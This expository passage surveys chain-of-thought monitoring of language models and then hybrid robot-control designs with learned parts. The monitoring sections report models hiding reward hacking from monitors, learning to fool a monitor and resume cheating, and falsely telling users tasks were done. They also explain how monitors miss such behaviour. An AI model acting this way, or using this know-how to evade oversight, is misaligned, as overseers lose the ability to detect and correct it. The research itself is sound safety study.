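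Even without loops, the trend among earlier models points towards more silent reasoning. According to the reanalysis, developers would probably have to stop lowering perplexity to halt this growth, and even that might not be enough, because changes of architecture can also increase silent reasoning. Pretraining directly aims to lower perplexity, so a model can end up leaving its steps unwritten even if its developer never trained it to skip them.

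## Overseeing a model with and without its written reasoning

The more useful a model's written reasoning is, the more an overseer loses when the model reasons silently. Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof no matter who wrote it, and readers can sometimes check steps in a chain of thought the same way, such as the equations in a word problem. But overseers mostly read a chain of thought to learn about the model, such as whether it cheated on a test or followed a user's mistaken hint. For that purpose the text is only evidence, and it helps only if it differs when the model's behavior differs.

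Suppose a model cheats on half of its coding tasks by writing programs that recognize the tests and return the expected results. A monitor (a person or program that looks for cheating) that sees only the task description has to guess, and is right 50% of the time. If the model's written reasoning includes the trick in 80% of the cases where it cheats, and never otherwise, a monitor that reads the reasoning can be right 90% of the time. If the model writes the same innocent reasoning whether or not it cheats, the monitor is again right only 50% of the time, even if every sentence it reads is true.

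### What the text has to contain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derived a limit on how much reading the reasoning can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the model's output and Y the property of the output that the monitor looks for. If δ is the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading Z as well as X, then

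0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Y once X is known. In the coding example it is 0.42 nats, so the upper bound on the gain is 0.92, while the actual gain is 0.40. The bound is loose, but it shows that a text can't help any monitor if it adds no information about Y.

A chain of thought can also reveal a lot about the output and nothing about the property:

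I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

If the reasoning shows that a program will sort a list before searching it, but not that the program will recognize the tests, all of the reasoning's information is in the last term. A model that needs its written steps to solve a task may therefore still be hard to monitor.

Real monitors also fall short of the ideal one. Anwar and colleagues divide the monitors' errors into an information gap, where the monitor can't work out from the text what the model will do, and an elicitation error, where it misjudges an output it has predicted correctly. They expect elicitation errors to be the larger problem with current models, because a persuasive excuse can distract a monitor. If a model reasons in a private code, the information gap could become the larger problem. Using a copy of the model as the monitor would remove this gap, but the overseer would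 then have to trust the copy.

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that most of a model's reasoning happens in its hidden states and that the text gives only partial access to them. Wang makes an exception for systems whose answers must depend on the text, such as those where an ordinary program executes the written steps.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

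*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims that people often treat as one when they call a model's reasoning transparent.

| Property | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see the reasoning? | The developer hides or summarizes it |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | The text leaves out what decided the answer, or justifies it afterwards |
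| Localizability | Can researchers find a small part of the network that controls the behaviour? | The computation is spread out, or the method misses it |
| Monitorability | Can a monitor detect the behaviour better than a simple baseline? | The evidence is there, but the monitor can't interpret it |

In the first case study, the monitor failed for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Three open models looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. In one, DeepSeek-14B, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal numbers associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning and the answer share a cause (p = 0.051).

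A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, so it did not have to rely on the reasoning being faithful. For DeepSeek-14B, its grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across the three models it graded, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

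In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jurors were checking an argument in ordinary language, as a mathematician checks an informal proof, and they missed a plausible but false step. Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better monitors.

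In the other case study, the monitor succeeded, but the researchers did not learn how the behaviour arose. They took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a statement that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose that option in 112 cases. A GPT-5.4 monitor then correctly classified all 22 cases in a selected set, in half of which the hint had changed the model's answer. But a rule that only compared the final answer with the hint would have done equally well, so the result doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

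Most of the traces (73%) mentioned the expert, though a mention doesn't show how the hint affected the answer. Seven activation-patching experiments, which copied numbers from the unhinted run into the hinted one, found no compact part of the network responsible for the effect. Li and colleagues conclude that a university could use this monitor to flag answers swayed by a hint on similar questions, but shouldn't present the trace to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

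### Testing monitors on known behaviour

To measure monitorability, researchers need cases in which they know what the model did without relying on its reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. If a hint makes the model choose a different answer, the monitor should find signs of the hint's influence.
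- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solution methods. One asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres before it decays, and experts listed three routes to the answer. If the model gets it right, the monitor should be able to identify one of them in the reasoning.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that leaves an unambiguous result. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect it.

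The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags half of all cases at random has a g-mean² of 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Accuracy would be misleading, because a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate for a model that cheats 1% of the time. The F1 score also depends on how often the behaviour occurs. A monitor with true positive and true negative rates of 99% has an F1 of 0.99 if half of the cases are positive, but only 0.66 if 1% are. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases, which makes g-mean² suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates.

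Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer by chance. Suppose it picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. Then the hint is responsible for at least (85 − 25)/85, or 71%, of the answers that match the hint. Guan and colleagues give a full sensitivity score to any monitor that flags at least that share.

This can overstate a monitor's performance. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint accounts for 94% of the matching answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of them and still receive a full score. Selecting problems where the hint had an effect can also exaggerate that effect, since random variation will have caused some of the selections. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies these tests to a newer model, therefore uses one set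 of responses to choose the problems and another to score them.

Guan and colleagues tested several reasoning models, using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. The monitor did poorly when it saw only the models' actions and final answers, much better when it saw only the chain of thought, and generally best when it saw everything. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In all but one set of outcome tests, the only missed cases the researchers found seemed to be labelling mistakes.

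The exception was a set of impossible tasks with broken tools or missing information, where the model misbehaved by falsely telling the user that the work was done. A model can tell this lie without any reasoning, so its written reasoning may contain no trace of it. Monitorability was also very low in a test of whether models side with users in personal disputes.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's own models look easier to monitor than other companies' models. The comparison also predates the growth in silent reasoning described in the previous section. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary on GPT-6 Astra's system card, chain-of-thought monitoring is substantially less effective for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and denies that changes in architecture or direct pressure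 on the reasoning text caused it.

Overseers can sometimes get more text to read by asking a model follow-up questions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes asking questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the model still had access to its original reasoning. Reading the new reasoning improved detection, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Reading its direct replies helped less.

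### The price of monitorability

A small model may need to write out several steps of reasoning that a large model can do silently. OpenAI tested whether this makes small models easier to monitor than large models of the same ability.

The researchers trained a family of models whose amounts of pretraining differed by up to about 100 times. They gave each model reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran it with different amounts of reasoning. They measured capability as the average success rate on three benchmarks in those fields. They found that a small model reasoning at length could generally match the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, though it used more computation in total.

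For example, suppose a large model solves a problem after 1,000 tokens, and a smaller model that uses a tenth of the computation per token needs 15,000 tokens to do as well. The smaller model uses 1.5 times as much computation in total and gives the monitor 15 times as much text.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two drawbacks of choosing the small model over the large one. The first is the extra computing the small model needs to match the large model's capability. The second is a loss of capability, because a developer willing to use more computing could instead let the large model reason for longer, which would make it more capable. Choosing the small model gives up that improvement in exchange for reasoning that is much easier to monitor. In OpenAI's experiments, the loss of capability was small.

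The finding applies to a large model that would otherwise run with little reasoning. It doesn't show that a small model can match the best performance of a large one that reasons at length. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend. The benchmarks resembled the training tasks, so the exchange may be less favourable on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI also didn't count users' waiting time, which could rule out long reasoning in some products.

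### Monitoring latent reasoning

Latent chains of thought produce no text to read, but someone with access to the model can examine its internal states. Ferreira and colleagues tested how well this works on the 1-billion-parameter Llama models whose accuracy they had compared, including models trained with CODI and SIM-CoT to reason in latent steps.

They added a sentence to the question such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The suggested answer was always correct. The monitor had to detect whether the model relied on the hint, meaning that the model gave the hinted answer with the sentence and a different answer without it. A model would rarely reach a wrong hinted answer by itself, so with wrong hints the final answer would have revealed the influence, as it did in Li and colleagues' study. With correct hints, the monitor had to distinguish a model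 that solved the problem from one that copied the answer.

The models did not reliably copy hints at first. A correct hint actually reduced CODI's accuracy on mathematics problems from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all the models to use hints, after which CODI scored 94.5% with a hint and 54.4% without one. They compared several monitors:

1. A simple rule flagged every answer that matched the hint.
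2. A language model, Qwen3-14B, read the written reasoning and judged whether the model had relied on the hint. It had no special training for this.
3. Other language models learned the same judgement from labelled examples. They read either the model's ordinary output or latent steps translated into text. One translation method, the logit lens, turns each hidden state into its most likely words, as Shen and colleagues did with CODI. The other used SIM-CoT's decoder.
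4. A probe learned from labelled examples to detect reliance on the hint from the model's internal states at the answer.

The table gives the AUROC of trained monitors, the probability that a monitor scores a random case of hint-reliance higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The first number in each pair is for problems like those in the training data and was derived from the reported change. The second is for a different dataset of the same general kind.

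| Model and text monitored | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Common sense, text | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI, logit lens | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, logit lens | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.53 |
| No steps, answer only | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |

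In mathematics, the written reasoning often revealed that the model had relied on the hint, because the model's final answer contradicted the last calculation. This happened in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint, compared with 4% of the others. Translating CODI's latent steps with the logit lens recovered much of this evidence, since the translations often contained numbers from the calculation. SIM-CoT's decoder was less useful, even though it was trained to reconstruct written steps.

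Such contradictions were less common on commonsense questions (26% against 7%), because a model can write plausible support for almost any answer to them. When the researchers created more contradictions by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the AUROC for written reasoning rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The translated latent steps were mostly unreadable, and SIM-CoT's decoder produced little more than the word "People". Probes still worked well on familiar questions, but the SIM-CoT probe was barely better than guessing on new ones.

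Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is not necessarily harder to monitor, and that the task and the access to internal states matter more. Their models had only 1 billion parameters, and the mathematics models had learned to reason in short equations. A larger model's latent steps could be much harder to translate. The study also covers only one behaviour, copying a hint, which the researchers deliberately trained into the models. Unlike many kinds of deception, this behaviour visibly affects the answer.

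The result is even harder to apply elsewhere because it depends on labelled examples. The researchers labelled each example by running the model with and without the hint and comparing the answers. An overseer worried about sabotage can't run an equivalent experiment without examples of sabotage. Qwen3-14B reached 0.88 on familiar mathematics problems by reading the written steps, without any labelled examples. The study had no comparable monitor for latent reasoning, so it doesn't show that anyone could detect an unfamiliar behaviour in latent steps.

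### Training that hides or reveals reasoning

A developer might penalize a model whenever a monitor detects cheating in its chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a little of this pressure could make a model more capable and better behaved. With too much, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. The paper recommends not training strongly against the reasoning text, even though this gives up some improvement in behaviour, and calls that loss a monitorability tax too.

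Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a more recent example, a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Solution features associated with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

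If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would think hacking had decreased.

Training can obfuscate a model's written reasoning even when a monitor grades only the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, because the answer follows from the reasoning, so training reinforces both.

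Guan and colleagues trained two models to hide information, to check whether their tests would detect it. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter and sometimes consisted of filler words such as "Weasel", and its overall monitorability score fell sharply. They penalized the other for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a narrower set of tests could easily have missed the change.

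Anwar and colleagues tried to train in the opposite direction, by rewarding reasoning that carries information about the output. For each prompt x, the model produces 16 chains of thought with their outputs. The reward for a chain of thought zᵢ and output oᵢ is based on

Îᵢ = log P(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log[(1/16) Σₖ P(oᵢ | zₖ, x)]

This measure compares the probability of an output after the reasoning that produced it with the output's average probability after all 16 chains of thought. If the first probability is 0.9 and the average is 0.3, the value is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the model would give the same output whatever reasoning it had written, the value is zero. No one has to label which outputs involve cheating.

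The researchers tested this on 7-billion-parameter models in three tasks that allowed cheating. In a Python task, a program could pass by recognizing the two tests the model had seen. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as a correct answer. In the third task, the model had to translate a theorem into Lean, but any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivially true one.

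In the mathematics and Lean tasks, training on the task reward alone made the models write genuine-looking reasoning and then cheat. Adding a reward for convincing a monitor that they weren't cheating made the monitor less accurate in all three tasks. In the Python task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. Adding the information reward as well eliminated cheating in the Python task, kept it from emerging in mathematics and made it less common in Lean.

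Another language model scored the finished models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it explained the answer:

| Rewards used in training | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility, or how easily a person could follow the text, was above 3.9 in every case, even when the model was hiding its cheating. Coverage can be misleading too. In mathematics, it rose from 2.13 to 3.27 when the monitor reward was added, although the monitor became worse at detecting cheating.

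A model might copy its answer into its reasoning to earn the information reward. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A language-model judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases, and the researchers consider the overall effect small. But the coverage score fell from 3.81 to 3.52, so telling the model about the reward changed how it wrote.

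The method also assumes that the property of interest depends on the output. This is true of whether a program cheats its tests, but may not be true of whether the model realizes it is being tested. The model could produce the same answer either way, so rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer would not encourage it to mention the test.

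## Hybrid designs: an exact calculation around a learned part

Where an exact calculation exists, as it often does in robotics, engineers can keep it and give a network only part of the job. The exact calculation can refine the network's answer, accept or reject it, supply most of the answer itself, or take control from the network when the system gets close to danger. Forward kinematics, for example, can check a joint angle more conclusively than any monitor can check a model's written reasoning.

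### Refining a learned guess

In the inverse kinematics example, a network's guess of (3°, 88°) left the hand of the two-link arm about 5.5 cm from the target (1, 1). An iterative solver can start from that guess. The error r and the Jacobian J there are

r = (0.0188, −0.0522)

J = [−1.052, −1.000; 0.981, −0.017]

with a semicolon between the rows of J. Solving J Δθ = r gives a change of (−3.01°, 2.09°), so the new angles are (−0.01°, 90.09°) and the error drops to about 1.4 mm. A second step leaves about a thousandth of a millimetre. Starting from (30°, 60°), the same solver needed three steps to get within 0.07 mm.

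The solver accepts an answer only when forward kinematics shows that the error is small enough, so a poor starting point doesn't make an accepted answer less accurate. But it can prevent the solver from finding an answer at all. A network trained by regression might output (44°, 2°), close to the average of the two solutions. The arm is then almost straight, and the solver's first step would turn the elbow by 1,922°, more than five full turns. Damping shortens such a step but slows the solver down. Even an accurate guess can lead to a solution in which the arm hits an obstacle.

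A good starting point need not come from a neural network. Yuan, Wan and Harada (2025), in *IKSel*, stored tens or hundreds of thousands of arm configurations in a searchable table, each with its hand pose and the pseudo-inverse J⁺ of its Jacobian (a substitute for the inverse that exists for any arm). For a new target, their program works as follows:

1. Look up the 200 stored configurations whose hand poses are closest to the target.
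2. For each one, estimate the joint movement needed, Δθ = J⁺ r, and start the solver from the one with the smallest movement.
3. If the solver has not converged after seven iterations, start again from a candidate whose joint angles are very different from those that failed.

The second step matters because a hand can be close to the target while the joints still have far to turn. Choosing by joint movement and allowing one retry raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points over taking the closest hand pose. Enlarging the table also raised the success rate, from 35.3% with 12,000 stored configurations to 87.2% with 151,200 on the six-joint UR3 arm. The larger table took up only 10.8 MB.

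Yuan and colleagues also started the solver from samples drawn by IKFlow, the generative model described earlier. The table compares these starts with IKSel's.

| Arm | IKFlow's average error before refinement | Solved from IKFlow's first sample | Solved from the best of 32 samples | Solved by IKSel with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVR0308 | 7.6 mm | 89.0% | 96.7% (14.1 ms) | 89.7% (2.2 ms) |
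| CVRB1213 | 50.7 mm | 82.5% | 95.1% (14.1 ms) | 88.2% (2.7 ms) |
| UR3 | 90.9 mm | 42.6% | 88.5% (16.3 ms) | 77.9% (3.2 ms) |
| ABB IRB 14050 | 26.1 mm | 90.7% | 98.6% (14.1 ms) | 96.8% (1.9 ms) |

The best of 32 samples gave the highest success rate on all four arms but took five to seven times as long as IKSel. Yuan and colleagues used the same IKFlow settings for every arm, and better tuning might have improved IKFlow's results. Even so, a network's guess is not always worth the time it takes to produce.

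Refinement is only as trustworthy as the calculation that guides it. In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) refined the guesses of DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen next. Before each action, their method adjusts the agent's estimate of its current situation to make the predicted future less uncertain. This improved performance on three-dimensional navigation tasks, especially for agents with little training. But the model is itself a network, so a refined estimate may agree with it and still be wrong about the world.

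### Proposing a path and checking it

Moving a robot arm past obstacles requires a path of joint angles. Classical planners such as RRT* find one by growing a tree of randomly chosen configurations from the starting position and keeping only branches that avoid collisions. If a path exists, the probability that RRT* finds one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, and the path it finds approaches the shortest possible. The search can take a long time for arms with many joints.

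Qureshi, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Planning Networks*, presented MPNet, in which a network proposes the path and RRT* is the fallback:

1. The network reads a description of the obstacles and extends one path from the start and another from the goal until a straight line can join them.
2. A collision checker tests each segment of the joined path.
3. The network tries again on any blocked segment. Some of its units switch off at random, so each attempt is different.
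4. If a segment is still blocked after a fixed number of attempts, RRT* plans that segment.
5. The program removes unnecessary points and checks the complete path before returning it.

The next table gives results in environments outside the training data. BIT*, a classical planner that is faster than RRT*, ran until its path was at most 5% longer than MPNet's.

| Problem | Solved by the network alone | Average time, network alone | Average time with the fallback | BIT* |
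|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2D | 98.3% | 0.02 s | 0.07 s | 0.65 s |
| Complex, 2D | 98.8% | 0.04 s | 0.14 s | 1.61 s |
| Complex, 3D | 97.8% | 0.07 s | 0.12 s | 0.20 s |
| Moving and turning a rigid object | 95.2% | 0.37 s | 0.41 s | 6.52 s |

MPNet solved every problem with the fallback. Its success rate was only about 60–70% without the retries in step 3.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that MPNet inherits the guarantee of RRT*, but their proof assumes that a path exists between every two points that RRT* has to join. The network might propose a point in a pocket of free space enclosed by obstacles. The point would pass the collision check, but no path could reach it from outside the pocket. RRT* would then fail to find a path, even if there was an easy route around the pocket. A program can avoid this by eventually discarding the network's points and planning from the original start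 to the original goal.

Qureshi and colleagues also used the network in a way that keeps the guarantee more directly. The network supplied the first samples for RRT*, which then returned to random sampling. This made RRT* at least 30 times faster in their examples. The design resembles proof search, in which a network proposes steps and a kernel accepts or rejects them.

### How much the network contributes

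A hybrid's good performance may come mostly from its classical part. In *Motion Policy Networks*, Fishman, Murali and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing MPNet's trained network with random samples and leaving the rest of the planner unchanged. On one set of 1,800 problems with cluttered tables, cubbyholes and dressers, the trained version solved 65.3% and the random one 55.3%. The paper describes the two as similar. The network added 8 to 10 percentage points on all three test sets, but most of the successes did not depend on it. The trained version also took longer, averaging 4.95 seconds per solved problem compared with 0.31, although the problems it solved may have been harder.

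Fishman and colleagues were promoting a rival system, MπNets, which moves the arm directly from camera data without a collision checker or a fallback. Trained on 3.27 million solutions, it solved 95.3% of the same problems. But when they trained both systems on a small set of simple tabletop problems and tested them on the harder set, MPNet solved 49.9% and MπNets 5.5%. MPNet's classical part thus helped most when the training data did not match the task. MπNets also collided in 11% of cases on problems that a more general planner could solve, whether or not the planner that produced its training data could solve them too, and it had no check to stop those movements.

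### A learned collision check

The collision check can take up to 90% of a planner's time. *Neural Collision Clearance Estimator for Batched Motion Planning* (Kew, Ichter and colleagues, 2019) describes ClearanceNet, a network trained to estimate the distance between a robot and the nearest obstacle. It could process thousands of configurations at once, up to 845 times faster than the exact geometric calculation, and it correctly classified 91% to 96% of them as colliding or free.

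Their planner builds its tree with these estimates, then checks every point of the finished path geometrically. If a point collides, the planner moves it in the direction that increases the estimated clearance fastest. If that fails, a classical planner repairs the path, starting with the broken part and backing up towards the original start if necessary. This avoids the problem of the closed-off pocket.

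If the network mistakes a collision for free space, the final check catches the error, and repairing the path takes extra time. If it mistakes free space for a collision, the planner discards a usable branch without ever checking it exactly. The planner therefore accepts predicted collisions more readily the longer it searches, and switches to exact planning if it finds no path.

| Environment | Average time, exact checks only | Average time with ClearanceNet | Solved, exact checks only | Solved with ClearanceNet |
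|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms and a block | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| Two arms and a model of R2-D2 | 2.8 s | 1.6 s | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| One arm and three movable objects | 4.9 s | 4.3 s | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Three mobile robots with arms | 89.8 s | 91.6 s | 63.5% | 70.7% |
| Fetch robot with shelves and cubes | 599 s | 417 s | 52.0% | 70.0% |

A check that was hundreds of times faster reduced total planning time by at most 42%, because the planner still had to build the tree, validate the path and repair it. For the Fetch robot, the average number of exact checks fell only from 617,500 to 436,700.

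Collecting the training data took 17 to 30 minutes, and training took about an hour. Kew and colleagues estimate that the learned part saves enough time to make up for this after fewer than 25 problems for the Fetch robot and after thousands in the three simplest environments, but never for the three mobile robots.

### The expected cost of a fallback

Every problem requires a pass through the network, at a cost c_network, and a check, at a cost c_check. If a fraction p of the answers fail the check, that fraction also requires a search at an average cost c_search. The expected cost per problem is therefore

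c_network + c_check + p × c_search

Suppose the network takes 50 ms, the check 10 ms and the search 2,000 ms. If 5% of answers fail, the average is 50 + 10 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 160 ms, which is 12.5 times faster than always searching. If 30% fail, it is 660 ms, or about three times faster. The hybrid is faster on average as long as

p < 1 − (c_network + c_check) / c_search

which is 97% in this example. Even a mediocre network can therefore save time if the check is fast and the search is slow.

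c_search has to be the average search time for problems that fail the check, which may be harder than usual. In the complex 2D environments, the network alone failed on only 1.2% of problems, yet adding the fallback raised MPNet's average time from 0.04 to 0.14 seconds. If the fallback explains the whole increase, each use took about 8 seconds, five times BIT*'s average time per problem. In the example above, a search time of 8 seconds for failed problems would raise the average from 160 to 460 ms.

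A program can also draw another guess from the network before it starts a search, as GenGenIK does for inverse kinematics. A second guess is worthwhile if it takes little time and often succeeds where the first one failed. If the network fails because its training data included nothing like the problem, more guesses may fail the same way.

### Adding a learned correction

An exact formula may be roughly right but leave out something that is hard to model, such as friction. A residual is a learned correction added to the formula's output:

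u = b(s) + f(s; θ)

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, b is the analytic base controller, f is the network, and u is the command the robot carries out.

TossingBot, which Andy Zeng and colleagues presented in 2019, uses this design to throw objects into boxes. Without air resistance, an object released at 45° needs a speed of √(g·d) to land at the same height a distance d away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a box 1.5 m away, that is 3.84 metres per second. A neural network uses images of the object to predict a correction to this speed, because a screwdriver held by its tip flies differently from a ball. After training, the robot landed about 85% of its throws in the right box, and the combination was more accurate than either the formula alone or a network that predicted the whole speed.

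Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) tested residuals on simulated robot arms in *Residual Policy Learning*. They first set the network's last layer to zero, so the robot started with exactly the behaviour of its base controller, and then trained the network by trial and error.

| Task | What the base controller got wrong | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Its search was short and coarse | About 50% | About 100% |
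| Push a slippery block | It expected over five times as much friction | About 45% | About 100% |
| Pick up and place a block | It overshot and oscillated | About 50% | About 100% |
| Pull a block with a hook | Its measurements were noisy | About 15% | About 80% |
| Pull varied objects with a hook | It knew nothing of their shapes or the bumps on the table | About 55% | Just under 80% |

In a sixth task, the residual also improved a base controller that used a learned model. A network trained without a base controller eventually matched the residual on the three tasks without a hook, but it needed about ten times as much experience to learn to pick up and place the block. This network learned nothing useful on the hook tasks, where a reward came only at the end and random movements almost never earned one.

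Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, trained a real arm to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the base controller succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, both alone and with a learned residual added. When the blocks were tilted, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and 15 of 20 with the residual. After about three hours of practice, the robot had learned to nudge the blocks into place.

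A system with a residual design can log the base command and the network's correction separately for each command it issues. An inspector can then recompute the base command and see how much the network changed it, but not why.

### What a residual does to a guarantee

A proof that the base controller is stable does not automatically apply once the network adds its correction. Johannink and colleagues state that their base controller is stable when the learned part is left out. Silver and colleagues wanted the correction never to make a good controller worse, but performance dropped early in training before recovering. The drop came from another network, which estimates how good each action is and was still inaccurate.

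A simple case shows what the guarantee needs. Let eₜ be the robot's distance from its intended path at step t, and suppose the base controller multiplies this error by a at every step, with |a| < 1. Without a residual, the error shrinks to zero. If the residual shifts the robot by rₜ, then

eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + rₜ

If the shift is never larger than R, applying this equation repeatedly gives

|eₜ| ≤ |a|ᵗ·|e₀| + R(1 + |a| + |a|² + …) = |a|ᵗ·|e₀| + R / (1 − |a|)

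The first term vanishes with time and the second does not. Suppose that a = 0.8, the robot starts on its path, and there is a wall 6 cm away:

| Residual | Largest possible error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | The robot stays on its path |
| At most 1 cm per step | 5 cm | The robot can drift but cannot reach the wall |
| At most 2 cm per step | 10 cm | A constant 2 cm push takes it past the wall's position in five steps |
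| 0.3 times the current error | No limit | A disturbance of 1 cm grows past 6 cm in 19 steps |

If the learned correction is at most 1 cm, the robot is still guaranteed not to hit the wall, but it is no longer guaranteed to return exactly to its path. Adding a learned correction to an exact calculation therefore preserves a guarantee only if the correction has a bound and the guarantee holds for every correction within that bound. A small average correction in testing doesn't establish such a bound, so the engineer has to enforce one outside the network, for instance by capping every correction at 1 cm.

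A tight bound also limits what the network can fix. Johannink and colleagues added a constant error to the base controller's commands, and the network learned to cancel it. A bound smaller than that error would have prevented this.

An engineer also has to be able to prove facts about the base. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the base is a network trained to imitate demonstrations, and its weights stay fixed while a second network learns the residual. The fixed base can help the second network learn, but it provides no analytic guarantee for the combined system to inherit.

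### Handing control to a trusted controller

Some systems let a network act freely until they get close to an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001 for complex control software in general. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. The module has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

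A cart is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s. The trusted controller can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs v²/4 metres to stop the cart from speed v, or 1 m from 2 m/s. The decision module checks the cart every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 1 m/s². If it accelerates at that rate for one interval, the cart travels 0.205 m, reaches 2.1 m/s and then needs another 1.103 m to stop. The module must therefore hand control to the trusted controller if the wall is less than 1.31 m away.

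A simpler rule, "brake when the wall is 1 m away", would fail. At 1.05 m, the learned controller could still accelerate, and at the next check the cart would need 1.103 m to stop but have only 0.845 m left.

A shield is a similar program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces only the unsafe ones. If the cart were 1.25 m from the wall, the shield would block full acceleration but let the cart coast for another interval, since coasting and then braking takes only 1.2 m. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in a 2018 paper. They computed the safe actions in advance from a simplified model of the surroundings and a formal statement of the rules.

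The guarantee of either design depends on the model of the system, the measurements and the trusted controller, but not on how the network works or what it learned. For example, if a wet floor halves the cart's braking to 1 m/s², a cart that accelerates from 1.31 m away and then brakes hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s.

The module reduces performance somewhat because it has to allow for the worst action the learned controller could take next. Calculating the safe states can also take a lot of computation. A system described by ten variables with 100 possible values each has 10²⁰ states, so engineers need a simpler model or a formula for a smaller region that they can prove safe. Some systems also have no simple safe action, such as an aeroplane in flight, which cannot just stop as a cart can.

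### Shared weaknesses

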